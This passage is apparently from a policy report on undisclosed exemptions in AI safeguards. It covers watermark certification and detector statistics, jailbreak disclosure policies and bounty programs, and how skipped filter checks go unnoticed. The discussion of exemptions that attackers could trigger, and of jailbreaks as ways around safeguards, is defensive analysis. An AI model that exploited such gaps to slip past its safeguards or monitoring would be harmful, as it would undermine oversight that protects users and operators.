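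NIST published that document as a second draft in January 2025 and still called it a draft in October 2026. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists planned guidelines for chat assistants and agents. The page was renamed after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". So far, it offers only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI.

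Rao and colleagues found that practitioners lacked trusted standards for monitoring AI systems in use. They also found comparatively little about "operational monitoring", which checks whether a system's infrastructure keeps working, in the 87 papers they reviewed and the three workshops. Skipped checks can easily go unnoticed here, because a security team may treat a filter's timeout as an operations problem while the operations team sees only that every user got an answer.

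### A certificate for watermarks

The most detailed proposal for putting exemptions on record concerns watermarks. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, suggest that a provider publish a certificate before releasing a system, sign every result from its detector, and monitor the watermark afterwards. They designed this to support compliance with Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, but the certificate would have no official status. These fields matter most for exemptions:

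| Field | What the provider would disclose |
|---|---|
| System identity | Versions of the model, watermark and detector, and when the secret key changes |
| Population | Languages, subjects, lengths, entropy, sampling settings and exclusions |
| Robustness | How error rates and inconclusive results change with each kind of editing |
| Security and abuse | Protection of the key, limits on detector queries, and tests of forgery and removal |
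| Monitoring | Signs of change, review dates, corrections and version history |

Exclusions would cover deliberate exemptions, including any the law allows. For example, Delbianco and colleagues note that the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 address source code and output meant only for other machines. The certificate would also have to include negative findings and the kinds of text the detector doesn't support.

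The detector itself would give one of three answers: the watermark is supported, it isn't supported, or the result is inconclusive. It compares a text's score with the scores of sample texts of the same kind, some marked and some unmarked:

*p*₀ = (1 + number of unmarked samples that score at least as high) / (1 + number of unmarked samples)

*p*₁ = (1 + number of marked samples that score no higher) / (1 + number of marked samples)

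In their simulation, Delbianco and colleagues rule out "unmarked" if *p*₀ is 1% or less, and "marked" if *p*₁ is 10% or less. The limit for ruling out "unmarked" is stricter because wrongly attributing a text to an AI company's model usually does more harm than missing a mark. Suppose four of 999 unmarked samples score at least as high as the text, and 300 of 999 marked samples score no higher. Then *p*₀ is 0.5% and *p*₁ is 30.1%, so only "marked" remains and the detector reports support for the watermark. If both possibilities remain, or neither does, the result is inconclusive.

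These error rates hold only if the calibration samples resemble the text being judged. Delbianco and colleagues calibrated a simulated detector on unedited text, then replaced 15% of the tokens in the texts it judged. The detector wrongly ruled out the watermark in 80% to 99.8% of marked texts, instead of about 10%. An undisclosed exemption could cause the same kind of error, because fully watermarked samples don't represent texts in which the software partly switched the watermark off.

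Detection depends on entropy, meaning how unpredictable the model's word choices are, as much as on length. With 1,600 scored tokens and 15% of tokens replaced, the detector was inconclusive for 5% of texts when entropy was fairly high and 52% when it was lower. A certificate that listed only lengths and edits would be the same for both cases.

The simulation also suggests that the EU code's 200-token threshold is low as a guide to when a watermark can be detected. With 10% of tokens replaced, the detector identified only 24% of marked texts at 200 tokens, compared with 90% at 3,200. The simulated watermark used a single tournament round and the only edits were random substitutions, so real detection rates could be much higher or lower.

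Exempting tokens from a watermark weakens the evidence in the same way that editing them does. If a share *ρ* of tokens still carries the mark, the evidence is proportional to *ρ* when the detector can identify those tokens, and to *ρ*² when it can't, because the unmarked tokens dilute the score. When an exemption leaves 30% of tokens unmarked, a text must be about 1.4 times as long to provide the same evidence in the first case, and about twice as long in the second. Certificates should therefore state whether the detector can identify exempt tokens, as it usually can with repeated phrases.

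Each signed report would contain a fingerprint of the exact text, the versions used, the scores, the conclusion and whether the text falls within the certificate's scope. It must never present a score as the probability that AI wrote the text. Even a correct negative result doesn't show that a human wrote the text, partly because a provider's exemptions can leave AI text unmarked.

After release, the provider would track changes in scores, complaints about false attribution and attempts to abuse the detector. It would create a new version after any material change to the model, tokenizer, detector or calibration, and should do the same when an exemption changes. For example, Anthropic has changed its warnings about unreliable watermarks, and an auditor could use a version history to find which warning applied when Claude wrote a particular text.

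Under the proposal, providers would disclose their exclusions but not the skip rates, so a provider could list "repeated phrases" without saying whether they make up 1% or 30% of its output. Delbianco and colleagues also point out that the EU code lets providers restrict access to a detector that isn't reliable enough, so a provider that neglects its detector may face less outside scrutiny.

### Whether to publish exemptions

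Publishing an exemption can help attackers because they learn which condition to bring about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, accept a similar argument about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. They write that openly posting a powerful jailbreak isn't safe before the company has fixed it.

But secrecy helps only to the extent that it makes the exemption harder for attackers to discover. If anyone can download the software, an attacker can read the code and test it in private, with almost no effort or risk. For a hosted service that bans suspicious accounts, finding an unpublished limit could take many risky attempts. Secrecy also affects customers, who can't choose a safer default or look for skipped checks if they don't know about the exemption.

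Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work in AI safety research, argue that companies' current terms restrict disclosure too much. Anthropic's bounty program for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are resolved, and OpenAI's terms are similar. Anthropic's program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies.

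Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work and don't suit a disclosure program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this. The argument is even weaker for exemptions, because a developer can often change a default or a time limit in an afternoon.

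Official bodies favour more reporting of weaknesses in safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre consider bounty programs a useful way to find them. NIST recommends publishing a disclosure policy and promising not to sue researchers who follow it in good faith or restrict their accounts.

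Software security has long relied on embargoes, in which a researcher keeps a flaw secret for a few months while the company repairs it. This works less well for an exemption, because the company already knows about it and may intend to keep it. A fixed deadline would still help, because by then the company would have to remove the exemption, make it harder to trigger, or explain publicly why it accepts the risk.

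How much a company publishes about an exemption should depend on who can trigger it. A company can safely describe what happens in an outage, as Microsoft does, because few users can cause one and every customer needs to plan for it. If any user can trigger the exemption, the company could publish its existence, skip rate and possible harm, but give the exact limit only to auditors until it has reduced the danger. NIST recommends sharing as much about safeguards as possible without making them ineffective. If publishing an exemption's details would make the safeguard ineffective, keeping them secret permanently is a poor solution, because the safeguard would then depend on nobody discovering them.

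Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company at once and publish how long each took to fix the problem. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. A clearinghouse would be especially useful for exemptions in shared gateways and toolkits, because one unsafe default can affect thousands of applications whose developers don't know it exists.

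Companies may hesitate to write down their exemptions, because a list of conditions in which a safeguard doesn't run is a record of known risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that such a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If regulators required the list, companies could no longer protect themselves by not making one.
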